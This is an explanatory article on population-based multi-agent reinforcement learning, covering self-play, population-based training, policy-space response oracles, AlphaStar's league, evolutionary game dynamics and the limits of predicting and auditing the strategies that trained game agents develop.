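# Predicting and auditing strategies produced by population-based multi-agent training

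## How population-based multi-agent training works

Population-based multi-agent training is a family of machine-learning methods in which many agents learn at once by playing with and against one another. An outer procedure copies the successful agents and alters the copies, or adds new agents to counter the existing ones. Researchers have used it mainly for games. Agents trained this way have won more often than strong human players at Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, and others have reached the top human league of the strategy game StarCraft II.

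The designer of such a system supplies the rules of the game, a measure of success and a learning algorithm, but not the tactics. Some of the Capture the Flag agents learned to wait in the opposing base until the flag reappeared there, although waiting itself earned no reward. Such a tactic is called an emergent strategy because it arose from training without a designer specifying or directly rewarding it. Emergent strategies are a large part of the reason for using these methods, but they also make the agents hard to predict, because no document tells users what the agents will do. The mechanics of the training determine what users can find out, and when.

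### Policies, rewards and best responses

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed is its policy. This is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better consequences become more probable. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the quantity to maximise, the return, as

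$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

A strategy is a recognisable pattern of behaviour that a policy carries out over time, including how the policy would react to events that have not occurred. The policy is the whole network, which may use one strategy, such as guarding the home base, in some situations and do many other things in others.

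Other agents complicate the picture. A co-player is any other agent, partner or opponent, that an agent meets. If the co-players' policies stay fixed, they are in effect part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The policy that scores highest against given, fixed co-players is a best response to them:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i'} \; u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$$

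Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

Rock-paper-scissors shows both ideas. It is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The table gives the row player's payoff.

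| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always shows rock is paper. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with probability one third, which gives an average payoff of 0, called the value of the game. The exploitability of a fixed policy is how much more than this value a best-responding opponent wins against it on average. It is 1 for always showing rock and 0 for the even mixture.

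An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Murphy gives payoffs under which mutual defection is the only equilibrium and each player loses 3, though each would lose only 1 if both cooperated. Many games also have several equilibria with different payoffs. An equilibrium also leaves open what a player would do in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. An agent's off-path behaviour is what it would do in situations that ordinary play does not reach, and this behaviour causes much of the difficulty in auditing trained agents.

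### Why plain self-play can circle

The simplest way to train an agent to play a game is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. It always has an opponent of its own strength and needs no human expert. Self-play has worked very well for chess and Go.

Self-play works less well in non-transitive games, where A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Suppose the current policy always plays rock. The learner trains against a copy of it and learns to play paper, the best response. Training against paper then produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again. After three rounds, the policy is back where it began. Each round looked like progress because the new policy beat the previous one, but exploitability stayed at 1 throughout.

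Practical training changes strategies in small steps rather than jumping from rock to paper, but it can still cycle. Murphy describes two learners who each follow their own payoff gradient in a game with only two actions; for some payoffs, their strategies never settle. In StarCraft, the cycles run through army compositions and build orders. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues observe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-play learns quickly in the game but may repeat such cycles indefinitely.

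Fictitious play, an old remedy for this cycling, has the learner respond to an even mixture of all earlier policies instead of the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock switches first to paper. Against half rock and half paper, the best reply is paper again, with an expected payoff of ½ compared with 0 for scissors. Scissors becomes the better reply only once paper makes up enough of the mixture. The cycling therefore slows, and in two-player zero-sum games the accumulated mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. Much of the play is wasted, however, because an agent that has improved for weeks still spends most of its games on opponents it beats almost every time.

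Researchers in evolutionary computation had run into the same difficulty in co-evolution, where an individual's fitness depends on the others it meets. According to *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), their work struggled with cycles and with forgetting, in which a trait that seems useless disappears and later turns out to have been useful. They responded by keeping an archive. The methods below all keep a population, a set of policies that train together or serve as one another's opponents and partners, but they differ in how they fill it.

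### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced population-based training (PBT) as a way of tuning neural networks, with no game necessarily involved. Training a network requires settings such as the learning rate, known as hyperparameters, and good values change as training goes on. PBT runs many networks in parallel, each with its own weights $\theta$ and hyperparameters $h$, and each worker repeats a short loop:

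1. Step: improve the weights by ordinary learning, $\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{step}(\theta \mid h)$.
2. Evaluate: measure fitness, $p \leftarrow \mathrm{eval}(\theta)$.
3. Exploit: after enough steps, compare $p$ with the rest of the population, and if another worker does better, copy its weights and hyperparameters.
4. Explore: alter the copied hyperparameters at random, then go back to the first step.

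The fitness in step 2 can differ from the quantity that learning improves in step 1. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the true score, $Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, is highest when both coordinates are zero, but workers can optimize only a stand-in, $\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$. Two workers start at (0.9, 0.9), one with $h = (1, 0)$ and the other with $h = (0, 1)$. Alone, each reduces one coordinate to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends with a true score of about 0.4. If workers can copy one another and change $h$, a worker can inherit weights with one coordinate already near zero and then reduce the other.

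This kind of selection is greedy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes how PBT produces a worse final network than a good hand-made schedule when it tunes the learning rate by current accuracy. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for a long time before lowering it, whereas PBT selects for immediate accuracy. The paper concerns single networks, but using a population of game-players does not remove the problem.

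The game version comes from *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), in which DeepMind trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A game lasts five minutes, and each player makes 4,500 decisions in that time.

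Each training game begins with matchmaking. The system draws a map and one agent $\pi_p$ at random, then draws three more agents with probabilities that depend on how evenly matched they are with the first:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi_p) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(P[\pi_p \text{ beats } \pi] - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

An agent with an even chance against $\pi_p$ gets relative weight 1. The weight is 0.61 if $\pi_p$ would win two games in three, 0.14 if it would win five in six, and 0.01 if it would practically always win. These chances are estimated from Elo ratings, with a player rated $\Delta$ above its opponent given a probability of $1/(1 + 10^{-\Delta/400})$ of winning. The four players are then split into teams at random, and a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings.

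Learning from the result alone did not work, since one win or loss at the end says very little about 4,500 decisions. The game does register thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent has its own table $\mathbf{w}_p$ that converts these events into reward. The designers fixed which events count for an agent and which against it, and gave every agent a random initial scale. After that the tables evolved. This gives two objectives, one inside the other:

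$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\pi_p\text{'s team wins})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the event that agent $p$ experiences at step $t$, $\phi_p$ is its set of hyperparameters and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the population. Both averages are over maps and the co-players from matchmaking. Reinforcement learning optimizes the inner objective, which is the agent's private reward. PBT optimizes the outer objective, which is the chance of winning, by changing the reward table and hyperparameters used to train the policy.

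To select agents, the system periodically compares one agent with another, using their ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. If the first agent does worse, it copies the second's policy, reward table and hyperparameters. (The published threshold is a win probability of 70 per cent, but the wording is unclear about which agent's probability this is.) Each copied reward weight and nearly every hyperparameter then has a 5 per cent chance of being raised or lowered by a fifth. The system then waits 1,000 games before changing the agent again, so that the agent has time to learn.

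### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) grow a population by repeatedly adding an approximate best response to a mixture of the current members. PSRO keeps every policy, whereas PBT overwrites those that perform poorly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed PSRO in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* as a common framework for several older methods.

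Everything turns on the meta-game: the table of average results when each policy in the population plays each other one, treated as a game in its own right. A move in the meta-game is the choice of a whole policy. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, divide each round into three phases. In the first, "complete", simulated games fill in the missing entries of the table $U$. In the second, "solve", a routine called the meta-solver computes from $U$ a mixture $\sigma_i$ over each player's policies, for instance a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. The third, "expand", trains a new policy for each player against the other players' mixtures and adds it to that player's set $\Pi_i$:

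$$\pi_i' \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}}\left[u_i(\pi, \pi_{-i})\right], \qquad \Pi_i \leftarrow \Pi_i \cup \{\pi_i'\}$$

During this third phase the opponents stand still, so any single-agent learning algorithm will do.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to run by hand. Let the population start with rock alone.

In round one, the table has a single entry, 0, and the only possible mixture puts all its weight on rock. Paper scores +1 against rock, so paper is added to the population.

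In round two, the table covers rock and paper. Paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the equilibrium of this two-policy game is pure paper. The best response to it in the full game is scissors, which again scores +1 and is added to the table.

In round three, the table contains all three policies. Each loses to one of the others, so the equilibrium can't put all its weight on a single policy and instead gives each a weight of one third. Every response scores exactly 0 against this mixture, so none improves on it and the procedure stops.

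At this point self-play goes back to rock, but PSRO does not, because its table still contains rock and paper when scissors is added. The formal stopping test uses regret, which Bighashdel and colleagues define as the most a player could gain by changing only their own strategy, $\rho_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)$. A set of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero.

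Lanctot and colleagues show that the older methods differ only in the mixture that a new policy trains against. The last column of this table follows from the payoffs above.

| Method | Weight of opponents in training | From a start at rock |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | all on the newest finished policy | paper, scissors, rock, and round again |
| Independent learning | all on the opponent's policy still in training | a moving target |
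| Fictitious play | equal on every finished policy | paper, paper, then a tie between paper and scissors |
| PSRO with a Nash meta-solver (double oracle) | equilibrium of the meta-game | paper, scissors, stop at one third each |

The guarantee behind the last row is limited to finite two-player zero-sum games. In these games, PSRO with a Nash meta-solver eventually reaches an equilibrium, provided that the learner keeps finding an improvement wherever one exists. This may require adding every strategy in the game, as it did for rock-paper-scissors, but Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many larger games the equilibrium uses only a small share of the strategies. The payoff table grows quickly, since $K$ policies for each of $n$ players make $K^n$ combinations. For example, ten policies for each of five players make 100,000 combinations.

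Outside two-player zero-sum games there may be many equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general, so people use other meta-solvers. The choice of meta-solver can determine which strategies training finds. Muller and colleagues construct a game with five strategies in which A, B, C and D beat one another in cycles, often by wide margins, and X narrowly beats all four, which makes it the best strategy to play. Their meta-solver is α-Rank, which scores policies by a random walk that keeps moving from the current policy to ones that beat it. Training that starts with C adds D, then A, then B. C then has the highest average payoff against the resulting mixture because it beats B by a very wide margin. Since C is already in the population, training stops without finding X.

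A Nash meta-solver would have found X, because X scores slightly above zero against the equilibrium of A, B, C and D, and none of those four does. Muller and colleagues also fixed the α-Rank version by choosing the new policy according to how much of the mixture it beats, regardless of the size of the wins. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it shows that two teams with the same game and the same learning algorithm can end up with different populations because of a setting that looks minor.

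In any game of interest, the best response is itself learned through reinforcement learning, which can miss better strategies. A failed search for a better response therefore gives only a lower bound on regret. Bighashdel and colleagues report the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for a result that nobody could show was not an equilibrium with the computing power available. A new policy may also overfit to the current equilibrium, because it gets no experience against population members that have zero weight. Lanctot and colleagues address this by giving every member a minimum probability. Recent variants of the method appear in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

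### Leagues and exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, with a method between self-play and PSRO that they call a league. Its learning agents regularly save frozen copies of themselves as new players, which stay available as opponents. Twelve agents were learning at any time, and after 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players.

With so many opponents, the choice of whom to play matters a lot. A learning agent A meets frozen player B with probability

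$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where $f$ is one of two weightings. The default, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, favours opponents that A loses to. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about A's own strength. Take three frozen players that A beats 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. With $p = 1$, the first weighting sends 7, 33 and 60 per cent of A's games to them, and the second 21, 58 and 21 per cent.

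Training emphasizes the hard cases because averages hide them. An agent that beats 899 opponents and always loses to the 900th has an average win rate of 99.9 per cent, so it has little incentive to fix a weakness that a human player could exploit in every game.

The league has three kinds of agent, all first trained to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. Main agents, the ones intended for use, are never reset to that starting point. They spend 35 per cent of their games on self-play, 50 per cent on past players of every kind, and 15 per cent on past main exploiters and on old main agents that they can no longer beat.

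Main exploiters are trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that wins fewer than a fifth of its games can practise against earlier, easier versions of them. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its initial policy, which imitates human play, so that it will look for a different weakness. A main exploiter does not need to play well in general. Even an attack that any competent opponent could refute is useful for training if the main agents cannot refute it, because they will keep facing it until they can.

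League exploiters train against all past players and look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. The league saves a copy of a league exploiter under a similar 70 per cent rule, after which the exploiter has a one-in-four chance of being reset. Main exploiters do not target league exploiters.

AlphaStar's main agents also receive a penalty for departing from the imitated human policy, and in part of their training they receive extra reward for following build orders from human games. Vinyals and colleagues found human data critical to good performance. It also keeps the search close to what people already do, so AlphaStar's strategies are probably easier to anticipate than those of the Capture the Flag population, which had no human games to start from.

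### Selection that no designer controls

In all these methods, the people who write the rules decide how selection works, but the outcome depends on the population, which is itself a product of earlier selection.

Matchmaking is the first example of this. The Capture the Flag formula is explicit, but it depends on the current ratings of 30 agents that keep changing. As an agent's rating rises above the others, it meets weak opponents less often, with their relative weight falling to the 0.01 calculated above. The agent then gets little practice against the clumsy or erratic play that human newcomers may show, though nobody decided that it should.

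Fitness is relative in the same way. In a population of 60 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 10 per cent scissors, paper averages +0.5, rock −0.2 and scissors −0.3. A rule that replaces the weakest strategy with copies of the strongest removes scissors first, although paper is about to take over and only scissors beats paper. PSRO and the league guard against this by keeping old policies, which plain PBT does not do. Elo ratings make the cycle harder to notice because they give each agent one number and derive every expected result from the differences. No three numbers can make A the favourite over B, B over C and C over A.

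Copying a winner transfers its whole network, including both the skills that made it win and how it would behave in situations its games never reached. If most of a population descends from one lucky ancestor, its members may share the same untested reactions, and matches among them will not reveal those reactions. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity and the greediness of PBT among the limitations of their Capture the Flag system. The initial weights, maps and mutations also depend on chance. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, and only comparing runs with different seeds can show how much of a result was luck.

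Designers can lose control of even the reward. In Capture the Flag, people chose the thirteen events and the criterion of winning, but evolution set the final relative rewards for events such as a tag and a captured flag. You therefore couldn't determine what the finished agents had learned to value from the original reward table.

### Predicting, auditing and monitoring

Finding out what such agents will do is really three tasks, which differ in when they happen and in what there is to examine.

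Prediction happens before training and draws on the game, the learning algorithm, the matchmaking rule and experience from earlier runs. No policy exists yet, so a prediction describes the kinds of strategy that training will tend to produce, ideally with an estimate of how many seeds out of a hundred will produce them. For PSRO on rock-paper-scissors, the prediction is exact. For 30 agents with evolving rewards, one might reasonably predict that defensive play will become common, but could hardly predict which corridor the agents will defend. Predicting at this stage is very useful in practice because changing the rules still takes almost no work.

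An audit is a planned test that can confirm or refute a stated claim about the behaviour of a policy or a population. It takes place after training and before deployment, when the policy is fixed. An examiner can run the policy through millions of games, test it against trained adversaries, place it in situations it would never have reached by itself, or inspect its network. "The agent is robust" is too vague to test, but "No opponent that trains against this agent for 100,000 games will win more than 30 per cent of the time" is testable. Passing that test supports the claim only for opponents with that training budget. Evidence for one claim also does not establish a related one. For example, AlphaStar played its rated games on the public server under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this estimates its strength under roughly stable conditions and does not directly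 measure how far people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

Monitoring begins when the agent is deployed. Examiners no longer choose its co-players. These include people who have studied the agent and other companies' agents that are still learning. Monitoring can therefore reveal behaviour that no one thought to test for. However, it records only what has happened, so it cannot show how the agent reacts to a rare event until that event occurs and the consequences are real. If the deployed agent keeps updating its weights, an unaudited policy gradually replaces the one that passed the audit.

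## What theory predicts before training

PSRO on rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to forecast exactly. Most attempts to forecast training in other games or with other learning rules start from evolutionary game theory, which models how the mix of strategies in a population changes as successful ones spread.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a large population contains several types of agent, each with one fixed strategy, and the agents meet in random pairs. Let $n_i$ be the number of agents of type $i$, and let $f_i$ be the type's fitness, the average payoff it currently earns. If each type multiplies in proportion to its fitness, then $\dot n_i = n_i f_i$, where the dot means the rate of change over time. The whole population $N$ then grows at the rate $\dot N = N\bar f$, where $\bar f$ is the mean fitness. The share of type $i$ is $p_i = n_i/N$, and differentiating this quotient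 gives

$$\dot p_i = \frac{\dot n_i}{N} - \frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{\dot N}{N} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

This is the replicator equation. Types that earn more than the average gain share, and types that earn less lose it.

In Hawk-Dove, a standard model of conflict over food, two animals meet over a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for the prize, while a dove yields to a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by 4, so each gets $(2-4)/2 = -1$ on average. The table gives the row player's payoff.

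| | hawk | dove |
|---|---|---|
| hawk | −1 | 2 |
| dove | 0 | 1 |

If 10 per cent of the population are hawks, a hawk earns $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.7$ on average and a dove earns $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The mean is $0.1 \times 1.7 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.98$, so the hawk share rises at the rate $0.1 \times (1.7 - 0.98) = 0.072$. For any hawk share $h$, the equation becomes

$$\dot h = h(1-h)(1-2h)$$

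which is positive below one half and negative above it. Every population that starts with some hawks and some doves therefore ends up half and half. At that point the average payoff is 0.5, although a population of doves alone would earn 1 each.

The equation can't introduce a new strategy. If $p_i$ is zero, its rate of change is also zero, so it stays at zero. The equation only shifts weight among strategies that somebody has already listed. An analyst could use it to forecast whether attackers or defenders will become more common in Capture the Flag, but not to predict that agents will start waiting in the opposing base for the flag to reappear.

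### From reproduction to learning

Reinforcement learners adjust their own behaviour instead of multiplying, but for some simple learning rules the mathematics is the same. In a rule that Cross proposed in 1973, an agent takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$, receives a payoff $r$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and shifts probability towards the action it has just taken:

$$p_i \leftarrow p_i + \alpha r (1 - p_i), \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j - \alpha r\, p_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

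Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Action $i$ gains when the agent takes it and loses when the agent takes anything else, so its expected change is

$$\alpha\, p_i f_i (1 - p_i) - \alpha\, p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j f_j = \alpha\, p_i (f_i - \bar f)$$

This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size, with the probability that a single agent plays hawk in place of the share of hawks in a population.

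Individual steps are much noisier than this average. Suppose an agent plays hawk 10 per cent of the time in a population that does the same, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and the Hawk-Dove payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If it plays hawk and meets a dove, its hawk probability rises from 0.10 to 0.19. If it plays dove and meets a dove, the probability falls to 0.093. The average change is only 0.0024. With smaller steps, the agent has many encounters before its probabilities change much, so the noise averages out. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that Cross's rule approaches the replicator equation as the steps shrink. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) cites this result as a formal link between the two fields.

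A similar result holds for policy gradient methods, which are much closer to current practice. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) derives their exact update for one-shot games and again gets the replicator formula, although the update applies to the parameters that determine the action probabilities, not to the probabilities themselves.

### Which games permit a forecast

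In the long run, a system that follows such an equation may settle at a fixed point, as Hawk-Dove does at one half, or cycle, as rock-paper-scissors does when the shares circle around one third each. It may also be chaotic, which means that it never settles or repeats, and two almost identical starting points soon lead to different paths. If the system settles at a stable fixed point, an analyst can name the strategy that training will produce. If it cycles, the analyst can list the strategies, but which one the final policy uses depends on when training stops. If it is chaotic, the analyst can usually forecast at most a range of behaviour or a long-run average.

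Potential games are the easiest to forecast. In these games, when one player changes strategy alone, a single quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Games with one reward shared by all players are an example. If players change strategy one at a time and only when they gain, the potential keeps rising, so they can't return to an earlier combination of strategies. There may still be several combinations at which they could stop, and predicting the outcome then means working out which one they will reach.

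*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a case in which theory gives a probability for each outcome. Two hunters choose between stag and hare. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. The players take turns revising their choices, usually picking the better option but sometimes making a mistake. With a moderate rate of mistakes, both hunt hare 85 per cent of the time and both hunt stag 12 per cent of the time. As mistakes become rare, the share for hare rises above 99.99 per cent. More training would not change this outcome. Hunting stag together gives the higher payoff, but a partner's mistake reduces a stag hunter's payoff from 4 to 1 and leaves a hare hunter's at 3.

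In two-player zero-sum games, the strongest guarantees apply to each player's average policy over time. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play on Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 steps, each player has shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time, which is close to the equilibrium of one half. But at every step the current policy is either "heads" or "tails", which has the maximum exploitability of 1. Another common rule, multiplicative weights, raises the probability of each action exponentially with its accumulated payoff. When the current policy starts near the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors, it moves away from it, and a standard measure of the distance rises from 0.036 to 1.20 over 2,000 steps, although the average policy still converges.

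Teams often deploy the last policy from training, but the guarantee covers the average of all the policies. PSRO avoids this problem because it returns a mixture over the policies it has kept, and its guarantee for these games covers that mixture. Changing the learning rule can also help. Consider a zero-sum game where one player picks a number $x$, the other picks $y$, and the payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$. Starting at (1, 1), 200 ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 increase the distance to equilibrium from 1.41 to 3.83. If each player first takes a trial step and uses the gradient found there, the distance falls to 0.52.

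Outside these classes, average play under multiplicative weights and similar rules still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This set is often large, so knowing that average play will approach it may narrow the forecast very little.

### The spinning top

Popular competitive games combine a ladder of skill with rock-paper-scissors cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that their strategies form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at its upper end because the best players have few styles left that can beat one another, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. Cycles are most common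 in the wide middle.

Part of this account is a theorem about the length of cycles. Suppose players can make $n$ bits' worth of moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. They can use those moves to signal which strategy each is following, then play to the result that a table assigns to that pair. Any pattern of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies therefore occurs somewhere in the game, including a single cycle through all of them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The theorem does not show that games have the shape of a spinning top, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that these strategies are strange and that people would hardly ever use them. Their evidence for the shape comes from measurements of nine games, in which they report finding it.

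The account implies that a large enough population guarantees convergence when strategies fall into layers, with every strategy in a higher layer beating every strategy below it and all cycles staying inside layers. Training keeps a fixed number of policies and repeatedly replaces one with a new policy that beats all the current members. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer that any member occupies.

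For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth strategy, X, that beats the other three. If training keeps only one opponent, it can cycle through the original three forever, as plain self-play does. If it keeps all three, only X can beat every opponent, so training has to move to X. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Here, two different opponents would be enough, because none of the original three strategies beats both.

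The condition is hard to quantify for a real game. A layer with $2^{1000}$ strategies would need an impossibly large population, so successful training must mostly avoid such layers or start above them. This may be one reason imitating human games helped AlphaStar so much, since a population that starts with competent play starts in higher layers, which contain fewer strategies.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tests the idea on records of real chess games. Cycles were common among players rated between 1300 and 1700, which the paper suggests may be one reason people get stuck at that level. Larger cycles generally required larger populations in training. However, the smallest population that worked did not always match the largest measured group of strategies, partly because the method for finding groups only approximates the layers in the theorem. Measuring layers also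 requires a broad collection of strategies. Human games supply one for chess, but the designer of a new game would have to train agents first.

### Chaos and the number of players

Sato and colleagues showed in 2002 that the replicator equation can be chaotic. Galla and Farmer found in 2013 that a learning rule closely related to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can also become chaotic in two-player games. In 2018, Sanders and colleagues found that chaos becomes more common as players are added. Population-based training involves many agents, so its results may be hard to forecast.

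Later work suggests that the number of players matters less than how many others each player responds to. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, study games in which agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, and each agent's payoff is the sum over its neighbours. The agents follow an idealised form of Q-learning, which amounts to the replicator equation plus a term that pulls towards random play. The exploration rate $T$ sets the strength of that pull. Learning converges to a unique resting point from any start if every agent's rate satisfies

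$$T > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma \, d$$

where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. The number $\sigma$ measures how far the interactions are from zero-sum. It is 0 if each pair plays a zero-sum game, and then any positive exploration is enough.

When $\sigma = 2$, a rate above 2 is enough to guarantee convergence in a ring, whether it has ten agents or ten thousand, because each agent has only two neighbours. If 100 agents all interact with one another, the condition requires a rate above 99. At a rate of 99, an agent with two actions chooses the one worth one point more 50.25 per cent of the time, so it is acting almost at random. At a rate of 2, it chooses the better action 62 per cent of the time. The condition is sufficient, so learning may also converge at lower rates.

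*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes Sanders's result as holding regardless of exploration, while the later paper's introduction limits it to low exploration. Both can be right, because adding players may make chaos more common at any fixed exploration rate, while enough exploration removes it for any fixed number of players. The connection to population-based training is indirect, because an agent that meets random opponents typically receives its average payoff rather than the sum, so each opponent's influence shrinks as the population grows. Dividing every payoff by the number of neighbours removes $d$ from the condition.

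Large steps cause a different problem, even in a game that should be easy. Suppose many drivers choose between two roads, and each road gets slower as more of them use it. This is a potential game, so learning in tiny steps approaches the equilibrium smoothly. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, analyse drivers who use multiplicative weights. If $x_n$ is the share on the first road in round $n$ and $b$ is its equilibrium share, then

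$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + (1 - x_n)\,e^{a(x_n - b)}}$$

where $a$ grows with both the learning rate and the number of drivers. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the deviation by about $1 - a\,b(1-b)$. With $b = 0.6$ and $a = 5$, the factor is −0.2, so the drivers overshoot slightly and soon settle. Doubling the number of drivers makes $a = 10$ and the factor −1.4, and every overshoot is then larger than the last until the drivers swing between the roads. At higher values still, the swings can become chaotic.

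Chaos can occur even if drivers adjust their learning rates. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove this for drivers who take smaller steps when one road has clearly been better on average and larger steps when the two look alike. For nearly all starting points, though, a running average of the difference in travel time between the roads settles. An analyst could therefore make some reliable predictions about traffic over a year, but very few about traffic on a particular day.

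### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learning rule can guarantee that players eventually reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if the rule is deterministic, changes smoothly with the players' current strategies, and ignores everything that happened before. This holds even for a rule that uses all the payoffs. The result weakens a common defence of Nash equilibrium as a forecast, which is that players who keep learning will eventually reach one.

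The proof uses a game with two players and three strategies each, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all possible strategy pairs. That space has no holes, but the loop does. A smooth rule that carried every starting point to the loop would have to deform the whole space into the loop, which is impossible, just as a disc can't be pushed entirely onto its rim without tearing. So from some starting points, the players will cycle, settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or drift away from an equilibrium after reaching it.

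Such a loop of equilibria is rare, and a tiny random change to the payoffs normally breaks it into separate points. For games without this degeneracy, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that always reaches an equilibrium by computing one first and then moving straight towards it. This doesn't help with prediction, because computing the equilibrium may take exponential time and already gives the answer.

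The obstacle remains even if we accept approximate equilibria. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the result extends to outcomes in which no player could gain more than about 0.09 by switching. It then also covers a range of games near the original one, because payoff changes much smaller than the permitted error don't remove the hole in the set of approximate equilibria.

The theorem does not cover many of the methods that people use. Fictitious play depends on the history of play, PSRO on its archive, and PBT on random mutations. Milionis and colleagues point to a random learning rule that almost certainly reaches approximate equilibria, so randomness can make a real difference. The theorem also does not show that the exceptions are common. They might only be an unstable resting point that the slightest noise would push the players away from. But the theorem does mean that an analyst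 cannot assume a list of a game's equilibria includes everything that learning can lead to.

### Simulating 200,000 learners

When the equations are too hard to solve, researchers can simulate a simplified population before they train the real one. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 agents, each with its own policy, in Stag Hunt, Hawk-Dove and rock-paper-scissors. At every step the program paired all the agents at random, had each pair play one round, and updated both policies. Thousands of steps took seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

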